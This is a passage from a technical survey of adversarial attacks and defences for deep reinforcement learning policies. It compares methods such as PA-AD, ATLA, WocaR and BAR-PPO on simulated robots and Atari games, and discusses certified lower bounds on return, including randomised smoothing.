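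Their own attack, PA-AD, divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the policy's action should change. The actor then searches for an observation in the box that produces this change, using the gradients of the policy network. For a robot, the director outputs a target action â and the actor looks for

ŝ = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − â‖

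In the small network, the director might choose −0.5, and the actor would find (0.4, 0.3). Against the walker, the director chooses six torques instead of 17 readings. On Pong, PA-AD reduced the score to −21 with the same budget and number of training steps as SA-RL.

Sun and colleagues prove that dividing the attack between a director and an actor still gives an optimal attack if both parts are optimal. For a stochastic policy, the director chooses a direction in which to move the action probabilities, and the actor moves them as far in that direction as the box allows. The expected future return at a state is an average over actions, weighted by these probabilities. If moving them in some direction lowers that average, moving them further lowers it more, so the attacker has no reason to stop before the limit. The proof assumes a finite MDP and an exact actor, but the implementation uses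 an approximate search. Unlike SA-RL, it also needs access to the policy network.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,410 / 636 / 160 | 2,869 / 1,086 / 804 | 1,836 / −660 / −356 | 1,759 / −872 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 2,652 / 1,076 / 856 | 3,668 / 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,624 / 3,028 / 2,512 | 4,662 / 2,511 / −1,296 |

*Average return under MAD / SA-RL / PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues*

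SA-PPO's walker policy earned a reward of 4,487 without an attack and kept most of it under MAD, but less than a quarter under PA-AD. Its Ant policy earned slightly more under MAD than without an attack (4,662 against 4,292), but PA-AD made it run backwards. Both attacks had the same budget, so the policies' steadiness under MAD did not make them safe. SA-RL, the other learned attack, did more damage than PA-AD to the ordinary HalfCheetah policy.

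### ATLA: training the policy and the attacker in turn

If an attacker can learn, the policy can learn against it. Zhang and colleagues' alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) aims at

max over π, min over ν of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], with aₜ drawn from π(· | ν(s₀), a₀, …, ν(sₜ))

The program alternates between one update of the attacker ν, with the policy held fixed, and one update of the policy, with the attacker held fixed. The policy therefore never trains against an attacker that has finished training against it.

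When the attacker is fixed, the policy faces a partially observable MDP, because it receives only ν(s) and several true states may produce the same reading. Earlier readings and actions can help distinguish those states. In the grid world, a planner given the attacker's strategy found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned almost the full reward. Robots are too complex for such planners, so Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next.

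They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA without LSTM | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
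| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

*Average return undisturbed / under the strongest of six attacks, including SA-RL*

Memory alone barely helped, and ATLA without memory or a smoothness penalty did worse than SA-PPO under attack on every robot. (Zhang and colleagues describe it as better on Hopper and Walker2d, but their table shows the opposite.) ATLA with both memory and the penalty was the most robust. On Ant, the penalty accounted for most of the gain, probably because an attacker with 111 readings to alter can exploit a rough network in many ways. But the penalty was not enough by itself. On Hopper, no penalty weight brought SA-PPO up to ATLA's return under attack, and the largest weight cut the undisturbed return to 1,436.

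ATLA agents trained for five million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with two million for ordinary PPO. This training protected them best against the kind of attacker they had trained with. PA-AD cut the full ATLA agent's reward to 1,224 on Walker2d and 220 on Ant, about a third and less than a tenth of its reward under the earlier attacks. Sun and colleagues then trained agents against PA-AD itself, a method they call PA-ATLA. These agents earned 2,248 on Walker2d and 2,986 on Ant under PA-AD. But on Hopper, PA-ATLA was also weaker against an attacker it hadn't trained with, earning 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under SA-RL.

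### WocaR: learning a worst-case value from output bounds

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced a defence that accounts for later damage without training an attacker. The method is called WocaR, short for "worst-case-aware robust". Output bounds already limit which actions an attacker can cause at each state. WocaR trains a second value network, Q_wc, which assumes that at every future step the attacker will cause the worst of them:

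Q_wc(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

A(s′) is the set of actions the policy could take at the next state under some allowed observation. For the small network, it is every mean action between −0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and Q_wc(s′, a′) = 50 + 20a′. The undisturbed action of −0.1 would give a target of 48.5, and the worst action, −0.5, gives 40.6. IBP puts the lower limit at −0.7, which gives 36.6, so loose bounds make the estimate too pessimistic. This extra pessimism also accumulates, because each state's target depends on the estimate for the next one.

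With exact values, this pessimism would make Q_wc a proven lower bound on the return under attack. WocaR's estimate isn't a proven bound, because a neural network only approximates the values and, for robots, WocaR searches for the worst action with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may miss it. Liang and colleagues found that during training the estimates followed the trend of the measured returns under PA-AD, though on a different scale.

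The policy then minimises a sum of three losses:

L_PPO + κ₁ L_worst + κ₂ · average of w(s) · max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

L_worst falls when the policy chooses actions with a high Q_wc. The last term is SA-PPO's penalty multiplied by a weight, w(s), equal to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in state s. The weight addresses the complaint that SA-PPO penalises a shift in torque equally whether or not it would topple the robot. In Pong, w(s) was high when the ball was near the agent's paddle and low when the choice of move hardly mattered.

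WocaR needs no extra simulation because Q_wc learns from the experience that ordinary training collects. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Liang and colleagues trained it for half as many steps as ATLA or RADIAL. They reported that on Walker2d it achieved 20 per cent more worst-case return than PA-ATLA in about half the running time. The WocaR walker lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA walker hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect was a habit suited to one particular attacker.

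On Atari, WocaR took 18 hours to train, about as long as RADIAL and half as long as SA-DQN. On BankHeist, with an attack budget of 3/255, all three scored between 1,176 and 1,214 under PGD. Under PA-AD, WocaR scored 754, RADIAL 508 and SA-DQN 489.

### The methods tested side by side

Each of these results comes from the team that proposed the winning method. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) propose their own method, BAR-PPO, but also retrain the earlier methods from the original code. They trained 17 agents per method, tested them under six attacks (random noise, critic, MAD, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD), and reported median performance.

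| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 1,763 / 79 | 4,662 / 4,507 / 336 | 5,048 / 918 / −213 | 5,381 / 1,768 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 3,045 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 4,833 / 997 | 4,780 / 3,759 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 5,114 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 2,558 / 993 | 2,531 / 2,316 / 426 | 4,739 / 2,961 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 4,205 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 3,150 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 4,373 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 4,543 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 3,689 / 1,830 |
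| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 3,437 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 4,750 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 4,729 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 4,843 / 2,825 |

*Average return undisturbed / under MAD / under the strongest of six attacks. ε = 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant*

RADIAL's Hopper policy earned 3,254 undisturbed and 2,558 under MAD, but only 993 under SA-RL. The SA-PPO walker kept 99 per cent of its return under MAD and 20 per cent under PA-AD. Even the ordinary PPO walker kept 4,507 of its 4,662 under MAD, but it earned only 336 under a stronger attack. In each case MAD did less than half the damage that the stronger attack did, yet it was the only attack the 2021 RADIAL paper reported in its table of robot results.

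SA-RL or PA-AD produced the lowest return in 17 of the 20 cases, and RS did in the other three. For example, WocaR's Hopper policy had a return of 1,452 under SA-RL but 1,171 under RS, so SA-RL had clearly not found the best attacker there. The last number in each cell is therefore only an upper limit on the worst-case return.

In the retest, RADIAL's walker earned less than half of the 5,252 that the RADIAL paper reports for it without an attack. Li and colleagues report a median agent, which may explain part of the gap. The original RADIAL agents trained for about four million steps, and Liang and colleagues observe that RADIAL needs more steps than WocaR to converge. If the retest used a shorter schedule for every method, it would have lowered RADIAL's score the most.

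### Why training for the worst case can spoil the policy

Li and colleagues also trained PPO solely to maximise its return under the strongest attacker, which is the same aim as ATLA's but without the other aids. The trained policies were much more robust but much less capable. On Ant, the lowest return under attack rose from −3,107 to 1,648, but the undisturbed return fell from 5,381 to 1,709. On HalfCheetah, the undisturbed return fell by 72 per cent.

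Li and colleagues argue that robustness and performance need not conflict if no allowed false observation would call for a different best action from the true one. Under that assumption, the ordinary optimal policy takes the best action whatever the attacker shows it, so it is also optimal under attack. Any conflict then comes from the way training searches for a policy. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. A strong attacker drives down the return of every fragile policy, and these fragile policies surround the robust ones. Training can get stuck at a mediocre robust policy because every route to a better one passes through policies that do badly under attack. In a problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution of this kind.

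The assumption is strong. It fails in the three-state example from the SA-PPO paper, where the attacker can swap states that require opposite actions. For a robot, the ideal torque usually changes a little with every reading, so the assumption can hold only approximately. But the explanation of how training gets stuck doesn't depend on this assumption, and it fits the collapse of the early PPO robots that trained under constant attack.

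BAR-PPO trains against a weaker attacker. At each step, it gives the policy the observation that causes the largest KL divergence, as MAD does, and trains the policy to earn a high return anyway. It adds the ordinary PPO objective as a guide. SA-PPO searches for the same observation but penalises the divergence itself, which BAR-PPO does not. Even without the guide, replacing the strongest attacker with this one raised the undisturbed return by 75 per cent on Hopper and 156 per cent on HalfCheetah, and it raised the worst-case return on all four robots. BAR-PPO had the best worst-case return on each robot in the table, by 4 per cent on Hopper and 154 per cent on Walker2d.

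Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead vary the attacker's strength from state to state. They give the example of a narrow bridge. In an open field, an attacker can hide almost everything from the agent, and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing nearly impossible, and if the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent never receives the reward it would need to learn from. They therefore limit the training attack so that an agent adapted to it could still achieve

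Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

Each Q is the value of the best possible policy under that condition. If the best policy could earn 100 without an attack and 10 under the worst one, α = 0.3 requires that a return of at least 37 remain achievable. An α of 0 allows the full attack, and an α of 1 allows none that lowers the best achievable return. In deep reinforcement learning, a learned network estimates the return at each attack strength, and training uses these estimates to choose the strength. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α worked better than a fixed or randomly chosen strength, producing policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their ordinary performance. A real attacker has no reason to obey this condition, so it helps the agent learn but gives no guarantee against an attack at full strength.

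### Treating robustness as a constraint, and reusing ordinary experience

SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR all depend on a fixed weight that balances ordinary performance against robustness, and someone has to find it by trial and error. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam and colleagues set a target for robustness instead. They maximise the ordinary return J(π) on condition that the return under the worst attacker, J(π̃), is at least d:

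max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) + λ [ J(π̃) − d ]

The weight λ rises while the policy misses the target d and falls once the policy meets it. Existing methods correspond to a fixed λ. One choice of d is the previous policy's worst-case return, so that each update should leave the policy at least as robust as before.

Nobody can measure J(π̃) exactly during training, so the method uses bounds on the gap J(π) − J(π̃) instead. In addition to the bound for RADIAL, Andam and colleagues derive one for WocaR that combines WocaR's loss with the total variation distance that SA-PPO limits. This bound multiplies that distance by twice the corrected factor in SA-PPO's bound, so it is no more useful as a certificate, and the constraint only guides training.

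In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam and colleagues take up the cost of planning ahead. ATLA needs extra episodes and WocaR needs an extra network, but their method, Advis, needs neither. It begins with RADIAL's worst-case probability for each recorded action and multiplies the ratios together over the episode:

weight = Πₜ π_wc(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

The average of weight × return over the recorded episodes estimates the policy's return under attack. Training can maximise this estimate or penalise the drop from the ordinary return. Multiplying the ratios makes the method account for a whole sequence of false observations, whereas RADIAL treats each step separately.

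It also makes the estimate unstable. In the earlier example, a good action had a worst-case ratio of 0.24. Ten such actions in a row have a combined weight of less than one in a million, so the episode adds almost nothing to the average. Advis reduces the problem by raising ε gradually, using short stretches of each episode and limiting extreme weights. As in RADIAL, the worst-case probabilities may be ones that no attacker could produce, and ordinary episodes contain little evidence about positions that only an attacked robot reaches. Despite these weaknesses, Andam and colleagues report better worst-case returns than existing methods on the simulated robots.

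### Which rankings survive

The same paper found that the settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another. A policy can therefore look robust because nobody tried the right settings. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR still beat ordinary PPO in these stricter tests. In Li and colleagues' table, they do so under the strongest attack on all four robots.

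The order among SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR is not consistent. WocaR is clearly ahead of the other two only on HalfCheetah, and it comes last on Ant. On Walker2d, it leads SA-PPO by 67 points, well within the variation between episodes. SA-PPO beats RADIAL on Hopper in both Li and colleagues' tests and the constrained-optimisation paper's. On Walker2d, SA-PPO leads RADIAL by 997 to 426 in Li and colleagues' tests but trails it in the constrained-optimisation paper's. RADIAL's large lead on Walker2d in its own paper, measured under MAD, doesn't appear in either set of tests.

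Adding SA-PPO's penalty usually helps a method that considers the consequences of an action. It raised ATLA's worst-case return on all four robots, though by only 20 points on Walker2d, and RADIAL's on all three robots where Andam and colleagues tried it. The penalty makes the policy smoother, which gives the attacker fewer ways to cause a bad action, and the other method's objective trains the robot to avoid positions where a bad action would be disastrous.

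*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) brings 17 algorithms under one interface and tests them with 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance to observations, actions, dynamics, rewards and timing. It includes ATLA with and without the smoothness penalty, but not RADIAL or WocaR, so its results can't settle the order above. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, although both declined markedly as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well, so a user who expects faulty sensors can't assume that a method designed for observation errors will be the best choice.

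### Attacks that change over time

A stationary attacker always responds to the same true state in the same way. No attacker can do better than the best stationary one if the policy is fixed and looks only at the current observation, and if the attacker sees the true state, has the same budget at every step and aims to lower the discounted return. The attacker's MDP then has a best strategy that depends only on the current state, so remembering past steps or varying the timing doesn't help.

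If the episode ends after 1,000 steps, the best attack may depend on how many are left. If the policy has a memory, the attacker must consider what is stored in that memory as well as where the robot is, so Zhang and colleagues also gave their attacker an LSTM when they tested LSTM policies.

A time-coupled attack breaks the condition on the budget. A drifting sensor, for example, can't be 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at the next. If δₜ is the change to the observation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

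|δₜ| ≤ ε and |δₜ − δₜ₋₁| ≤ η in every coordinate

where η is the most the change can vary between steps. The attacker's choice now depends on the previous change, so the true state alone no longer determines the best attack. If the definition of the state includes δₜ₋₁, the problem is an ordinary MDP again and SA-RL can solve it in the same way.

Coupling can't make the best attack stronger, because every sequence it permits is also permitted without it. A lower bound on the return that holds for all observations in the box therefore covers time-coupled attacks too. But coupling may not weaken the attack much. The attacker who shows (0.4, 0.3) at every step never changes δ, and does four times the damage of one who picks at random between the two largest deviations. MAD's objective doesn't reward pushing in the same direction from step to step, so a policy that passes a test with MAD may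 still fail with a slowly drifting sensor.

Another condition is that the policy stays fixed, which a defender can avoid by adapting during deployment. In the three-state example, the attacker shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. If the attacker never changes, an agent that learns from its rewards can learn how the states are being misreported. It then moves when it sees state 2, stays when it sees state 1, and earns the full 100, which no policy chosen in advance could guarantee.

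The advantage disappears once the attacker adapts too. If the attacker shows states 1 and 2 truthfully but shows state 2 when the agent is in state 3, the new policy chooses wrongly every time and its return falls back to 0.

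## From one certified action to a whole episode

The returns under attack in the comparisons above are only upper limits on the worst-case return, and establishing a lower limit requires a proof. Output bounds provide a proof for a single action at a single observation, but extending it to a whole episode is hard.

### What a one-step certificate proves

A one-step certificate applies to one fixed network, one observation and one budget ε. It covers every perturbation within that budget, including those that no known attack would find. It proves that none of them changes the action chosen by a discrete-action policy, or moves a robot's torques by more than a stated amount. Another training update or a larger ε requires new bounds, so SA-DQN could have every action certified on Pong at 1/255 and still collapse under an attack at 5/255.

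The certificate proves that an action is stable, but the action may still be bad. For example, a policy that ignores its input would get a certificate at every observation.

In a simulator, researchers know the true observation and can compute bounds around it. A robot in use has only the reading, which an attacker may have changed. But if the reading is within ε of the true observation, bounds computed over the ε-box around the reading contain the action the policy would have taken on the true observation. In the small network worked through earlier, suppose the true observation is (0.5, 0.2) and the attacker changes the reading to (0.4, 0.3). The policy then outputs −0.5. For ε = 0.1, IBP bounds the mean action around this reading between −0.9 and 0.1, which includes the clean action, −0.1. An operator who sees only the reading can't tell which value in the interval is the clean action,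 but knows that the output is within 0.6 of it.

An action is harder to certify from the reading than from the true observation, because the box around the reading extends up to 2ε from the true observation. For the two discrete actions whose scores differ by h₁, the difference is at least 0.1 throughout the box around the true observation, so the policy prefers the first action whatever the attacker shows. In the box around the reading (0.4, 0.3), h₁ can fall to 0, and the scores could tie. The policy still chooses correctly, but the reading alone is not enough to prove it. A system that has to certify its actions while in use therefore needs a wider margin than a test in a simulator would suggest.

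*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* avoids the term "certified defense" because every observation needs its own certificate. Training makes a proof at a new observation more likely to succeed, but the proof must still be computed. Similarly, an image classifier's "certified accuracy" is the share of test images for which the bounds prove the label correct, and each new image needs its own proof.

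### Why certified actions do not add up

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 at each. The bounds certify 99 of the actions, but at step 3 the attacker can cause an action that ends the episode before that step's reward, so the guaranteed return is 2. The 97 certificates after step 3 apply to states that the attacked agent may never reach. In another such episode, the bounds certify only 90 actions, but at the other ten steps every action earns the same reward and leads to the same next state, so the guaranteed return is 100.

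The action certification rate is the share of steps at which the bounds prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the action. The rate is 99 per cent in the first episode and 90 per cent in the second, yet the first episode has a far worse guarantee.

For discrete actions, a certification rate of 100 per cent does extend the guarantee to the whole episode. If the attacker can't change the first action, the second state is the same as it would be without an attack, given the same chance events, and so on to the end. SA-DQN reached this rate on Pong, so no attack within 1/255 could have lowered its score in those episodes.

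A robot's torques always shift a little, so this argument fails for SA-PPO. Even if the certified walker's limit of 0.18 on the total variation distance held at every step, the guaranteed probability of 100 identical actions in a row would be only 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Theorem 5 of the SA-PPO paper doesn't require identical actions, but it is uninformative at such distances.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, start from Theorem 5 and remove weights from the network. Pruning means setting some weights to 0, usually to make a network cheaper to run. They show that

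V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α c L̃ ε

where α is the factor from Theorem 5. L̃ is an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input, computed from the sizes of the weights in each layer. The constant c converts a shift in the output into a total variation distance. Setting a weight to 0 can't increase L̃, so it can't increase the bound. The guarantee concerns the return of the whole episode, allows the attacker the full budget at every step, and holds with certainty.

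The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, because a policy can become more fragile even as the bound on its loss falls. In the small network, the mean action near the true observation is s₁ − 3s₂. Removing the connection from s₁ to the second hidden unit changes the mean action to 2s₁ − 3s₂, because the removed weight had been cancelling part of another one. L̃ falls from 4.47 to 3.87, but with ε = 0.1 the largest shift an attacker can cause in the mean action rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

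The bound is also large. In the Hopper experiments, γ was 0.99, the spread of each torque was 0.1 and ε was 0.075. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker can reduce the policy's total discounted reward by at most 100, while the bound is about 5,900 times L̃. The bound is therefore informative only if L̃ is below about 0.017, which would require a network whose output hardly changes with its input. The proof also limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, but the box used in the experiments has corners beyond that limit.

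Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. They measured returns under attack and summarise the gain from moderate pruning as a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. Across the twelve combinations of three robots and four pruning methods, worst-case returns ranged from 0.81 to 1.66 times those of the unpruned policy. In two combinations, both on Walker2d, the pruned policy did worse than the unpruned one.

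### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Certifying actions is of little help when an action fails the check, because the robot still has to act. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the bounds to choose the action. Their method, CARRL, extends their earlier conference paper and works on an already trained Q-network. At each reading, it computes a lower bound on every action's Q-value over the box around the reading, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

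Suppose a robot must pass a pedestrian. At the observed sensor reading, going straight has a Q-value of 0.8 and swerving has 0.6. Over the box around that reading, the Q-value bounds are [0.2, 0.9] for going straight and [0.5, 0.7] for swerving. An ordinary Q-network goes straight because that action has the higher Q-value at the reading, while CARRL swerves because that action has the higher lower bound.

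The method also gives a limit on the value lost by not knowing the true state s. If ŝ is the reading, a the chosen action and a* the best action in the true state, then

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) ≤ max over a′ of Q_high(ŝ, a′) − Q_low(ŝ, a)

In the example, the limit is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It is guaranteed for any perturbation within the per-step budget, but it applies to the network's own Q-values, which Everett and colleagues assume are optimal.

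Under that assumption, these limits add up over an episode, unlike the certification rate. The expected return lost relative to the best policy equals the expected discounted sum of the gaps at the states that the attacked agent visits. The sum of the limits is usually too large to be useful. In the pedestrian task, a robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision, so four steps with a limit of 0.4 each exceed the range of rewards. The limits also depend on the readings, so they are available only as the episode unfolds. A trained network's Q-values are approximations, so a sum of certified gaps may understate the real loss.

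The measured results were much better than the certificates alone guarantee. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each step that a pole stays balanced on a moving cart, up to 200, a gradient attack of size 0.075 cut an ordinary Q-network's reward to 105. CARRL, assuming an ε of 0.1, restored the reward to 200, but each decision took 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.24. When CARRL assumed a much larger ε of 2.0 in the pedestrian task, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

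When Everett and colleagues replaced their fast bounds with tighter ones that were slower to compute, the robot chose the same action on over 99 per cent of steps for ε below 0.1.

A real sensor's error often has no fixed limit. For Gaussian errors, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers the worst case with 95 per cent confidence. That confidence applies to one measurement at one step. If errors are independent, the chance that a single sensor's error stays within ε for 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Guaranteeing the whole episode requires a larger ε, which makes the robot more cautious.

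### Following every action that an attacker could cause

Output bounds narrow the set of actions that an attacker can cause at each step. An action remains possible if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any action. If the bounds on two actions are [0.9, 1.1] and [0.6, 0.8], only the first action is possible. If they are [0.6, 1.4] and [0.5, 0.9], both actions are possible.

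*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* proposes the absolute worst-case reward, which is the lowest total reward over all sequences of possible actions. If the policy and the game are deterministic, this is a proven lower bound on the return under any attack within the per-step budget. It distinguishes harmless changes of action from disastrous ones, so it would give 2 and 100 in the two episodes above. But the search branches wherever more than one action is possible, so two possible actions at each of 100 frames make about 10³⁰ sequences.

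The greedy worst-case reward follows a single path instead:

1. Compute the bounds for the current frame and list the possible actions.
2. Take the possible action with the lowest Q-value, or the lowest probability for a policy such as A3C's.
3. Add the reward, move to the next frame and repeat until the game ends.

The computation grows only linearly with the length of the episode. The result is an estimate that can be too high or too low. It can be too high because the action with the lowest Q-value now need not lead to the lowest return. An attacker might do more damage by allowing a good action that leads to worse states later. The estimate can also be too low, because loose bounds can include actions that no perturbation could cause.

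Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on a Freeway task small enough for the full search, earning the first point within 80 frames. At three of the five budgets, the measures agreed in every episode. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40, and the greedy measure was too high in the remaining three. The action certification rate followed the absolute worst case less closely than the greedy measure did.

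| Game | Agent | Certification rate | Greedy worst-case reward | Score under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 1.000 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 0.894 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 1.000 | 30 | 30 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 0.998 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 0.976 | 1,197 | 1,237 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 0.981 | 1,345 | 1,350 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 0.602 | 0 | 44,300 |
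| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 0.994 | 45,770 | 44,445 |

*All with a budget of 1/255*

On Pong, RADIAL-DQN left about a tenth of its actions uncertified but still lost no reward on the greedy path, much like the second 100-step episode. On Freeway, SA-DQN had every action certified, but its policy was less good.

The largest disagreement is on RoadRunner, where SA-DQN kept 44,300 points under PGD but had a greedy worst-case reward of 0. A better attack might ruin it, or the bounds on the 40 per cent of frames that were uncertified might have been too loose, but we can't tell which from these two results. The same uncertainty applies to the ordinary A3C agent on Pong, which won every point under PGD at 1/255 but had a greedy worst-case reward of −21. RADIAL-DQN's greedy worst-case reward on RoadRunner, 45,770, is slightly above its undisturbed score of 44,495, but the gap of 1,275 is smaller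 than the greedy reward's standard error of 1,622.

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) make the full search feasible by narrowing the question. They look for the largest ε at which no attack can bring a simulated car into an unsafe state within 5, 10 or 15 steps. An unsafe state is a collision or a gap of less than one unit to another vehicle. They argue that attacks are rare, and that a driver under attack cares far more about avoiding a crash than about speed.

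Their policy uses one network to estimate the positions of the other vehicles from an image and a second to choose an action from those positions. Bounding the first network's output gives a box around the estimated positions, and bounding the second network's output over that box gives the possible actions.

The search, called TASC, starts with the drive without an attack, then raises ε in small steps. Wherever a larger ε makes a new action possible, the program simulates the branches that follow. It doesn't repeat the search below a point where the set of possible actions has stayed the same. When it finds an unsafe state, it returns the last ε that passed. This answer would be within one step of the true limit if the action sets were exact, but loose bounds make it lower than necessary, though still valid.

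At ten steps, TASC explored less than 0.01 per cent of the full tree in every scenario. For perturbations within a box, the certificate holds with certainty, even if every step uses the full perturbation budget. But it covers only a short drive from one known starting state. It also requires deterministic traffic that a simulator can reproduce, so it doesn't cover a driver who behaves differently from the simulated one.

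The certification results depended heavily on how the policy was trained. Wu and colleagues obtained no meaningful safety certificate for policies trained in the ordinary way or by standard adversarial training. RADIAL's loss gave the best results in some scenarios and poor ones in others. Combining RADIAL's loss with a second loss that penalises errors in the estimated positions under attack gave the most consistent balance of reward and certified safety.

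### Adding noise to certify the return

The methods so far trace bounds through the network, which becomes harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids this. The operator deliberately adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every reading before the policy receives it. An attacker who shifts a reading by δ then shifts only the centre of the noise. The total variation distance between the two noise distributions is

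D_TV = 2Φ( ‖δ‖ / 2σ ) − 1

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the shift and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. A shift as long as σ gives 0.38. Since the policy receives only a noisy sample, no action can become more or less likely by more than this amount, whatever the network computes. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the policy with worse information.

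In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022) apply the idea to the total reward. Their budget covers the whole episode:

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² ) ≤ ε

The attacker may decide how to spend it as the episode unfolds. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe the step that makes the proof work. To find the worst case, one may assume that the attacker spends the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. The problem for the whole episode then reduces to a single shifted Gaussian, so an outcome that has probability p without an attack still has a probability of at least

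Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

Suppose a smoothed policy balances the pole for all 200 steps in 95 per cent of episodes. Against an attacker with a total budget equal to σ, it still does so in at least 74 per cent, and its expected reward is at least 148. In practice the 95 per cent is an estimate from a finite number of simulated episodes, so the guarantee holds only with a certain confidence. It applies to the average over episodes and holds only if the operator keeps adding the noise.

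An episode budget is much smaller than a per-step budget with the same ε. SA-PPO's attacker may move each of the walker's 17 readings by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps, so the total length of its changes can reach 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5. To cover this attacker with ε/σ = 1, the operator would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 6.5. That would obscure the readings, whose own standard deviation is about 1. With σ = 0.05, the same ratio allows a total change of 0.05, or 0.0016 per step if the attacker spreads it evenly. A certified return from smoothing therefore isn't comparable to an SA-PPO or RADIAL score reported at the same ε.

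CROP (2022), another method based on smoothing, certifies single actions as well as returns. By the account of Li, Panda and Xiang, it averages each action's Q-value over noisy copies of the observation. The averaged values can change only gradually as the observation moves, so a clear lead for one action proves that the lead survives small perturbations. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action stays the same for any shift shorter than

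r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, this radius is 0.026. To bound the return, CROP can either run many noisy episodes and compute a statistical lower bound, or search through the action changes that an attacker could cause, much as in computing the absolute worst-case reward. The search gives tighter bounds.

These certificates concern the expected return, which can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang instead certify an exponential utility of the return G:

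U = (1/β) log E[ exp(βG) ], with β < 0

For small β, this is roughly the mean return minus |β|/2 times the variance of the return. A policy that always returns 50 has a utility of 50. A policy that returns 0 or 100 with equal probability has the same mean, but its utility is about 7 when β = −0.1.

They build on ReCePS (2024), which computes a lower bound on the expected return by convex optimisation. Their method replaces the attacker with a more powerful one that can choose any distribution of episodes close enough to the undisturbed one. Finding the worst such distribution means solving an optimisation problem with only two unknowns. They estimate the bound from simulated episodes and subtract a margin for sampling error, so that it holds with 99 per cent confidence.

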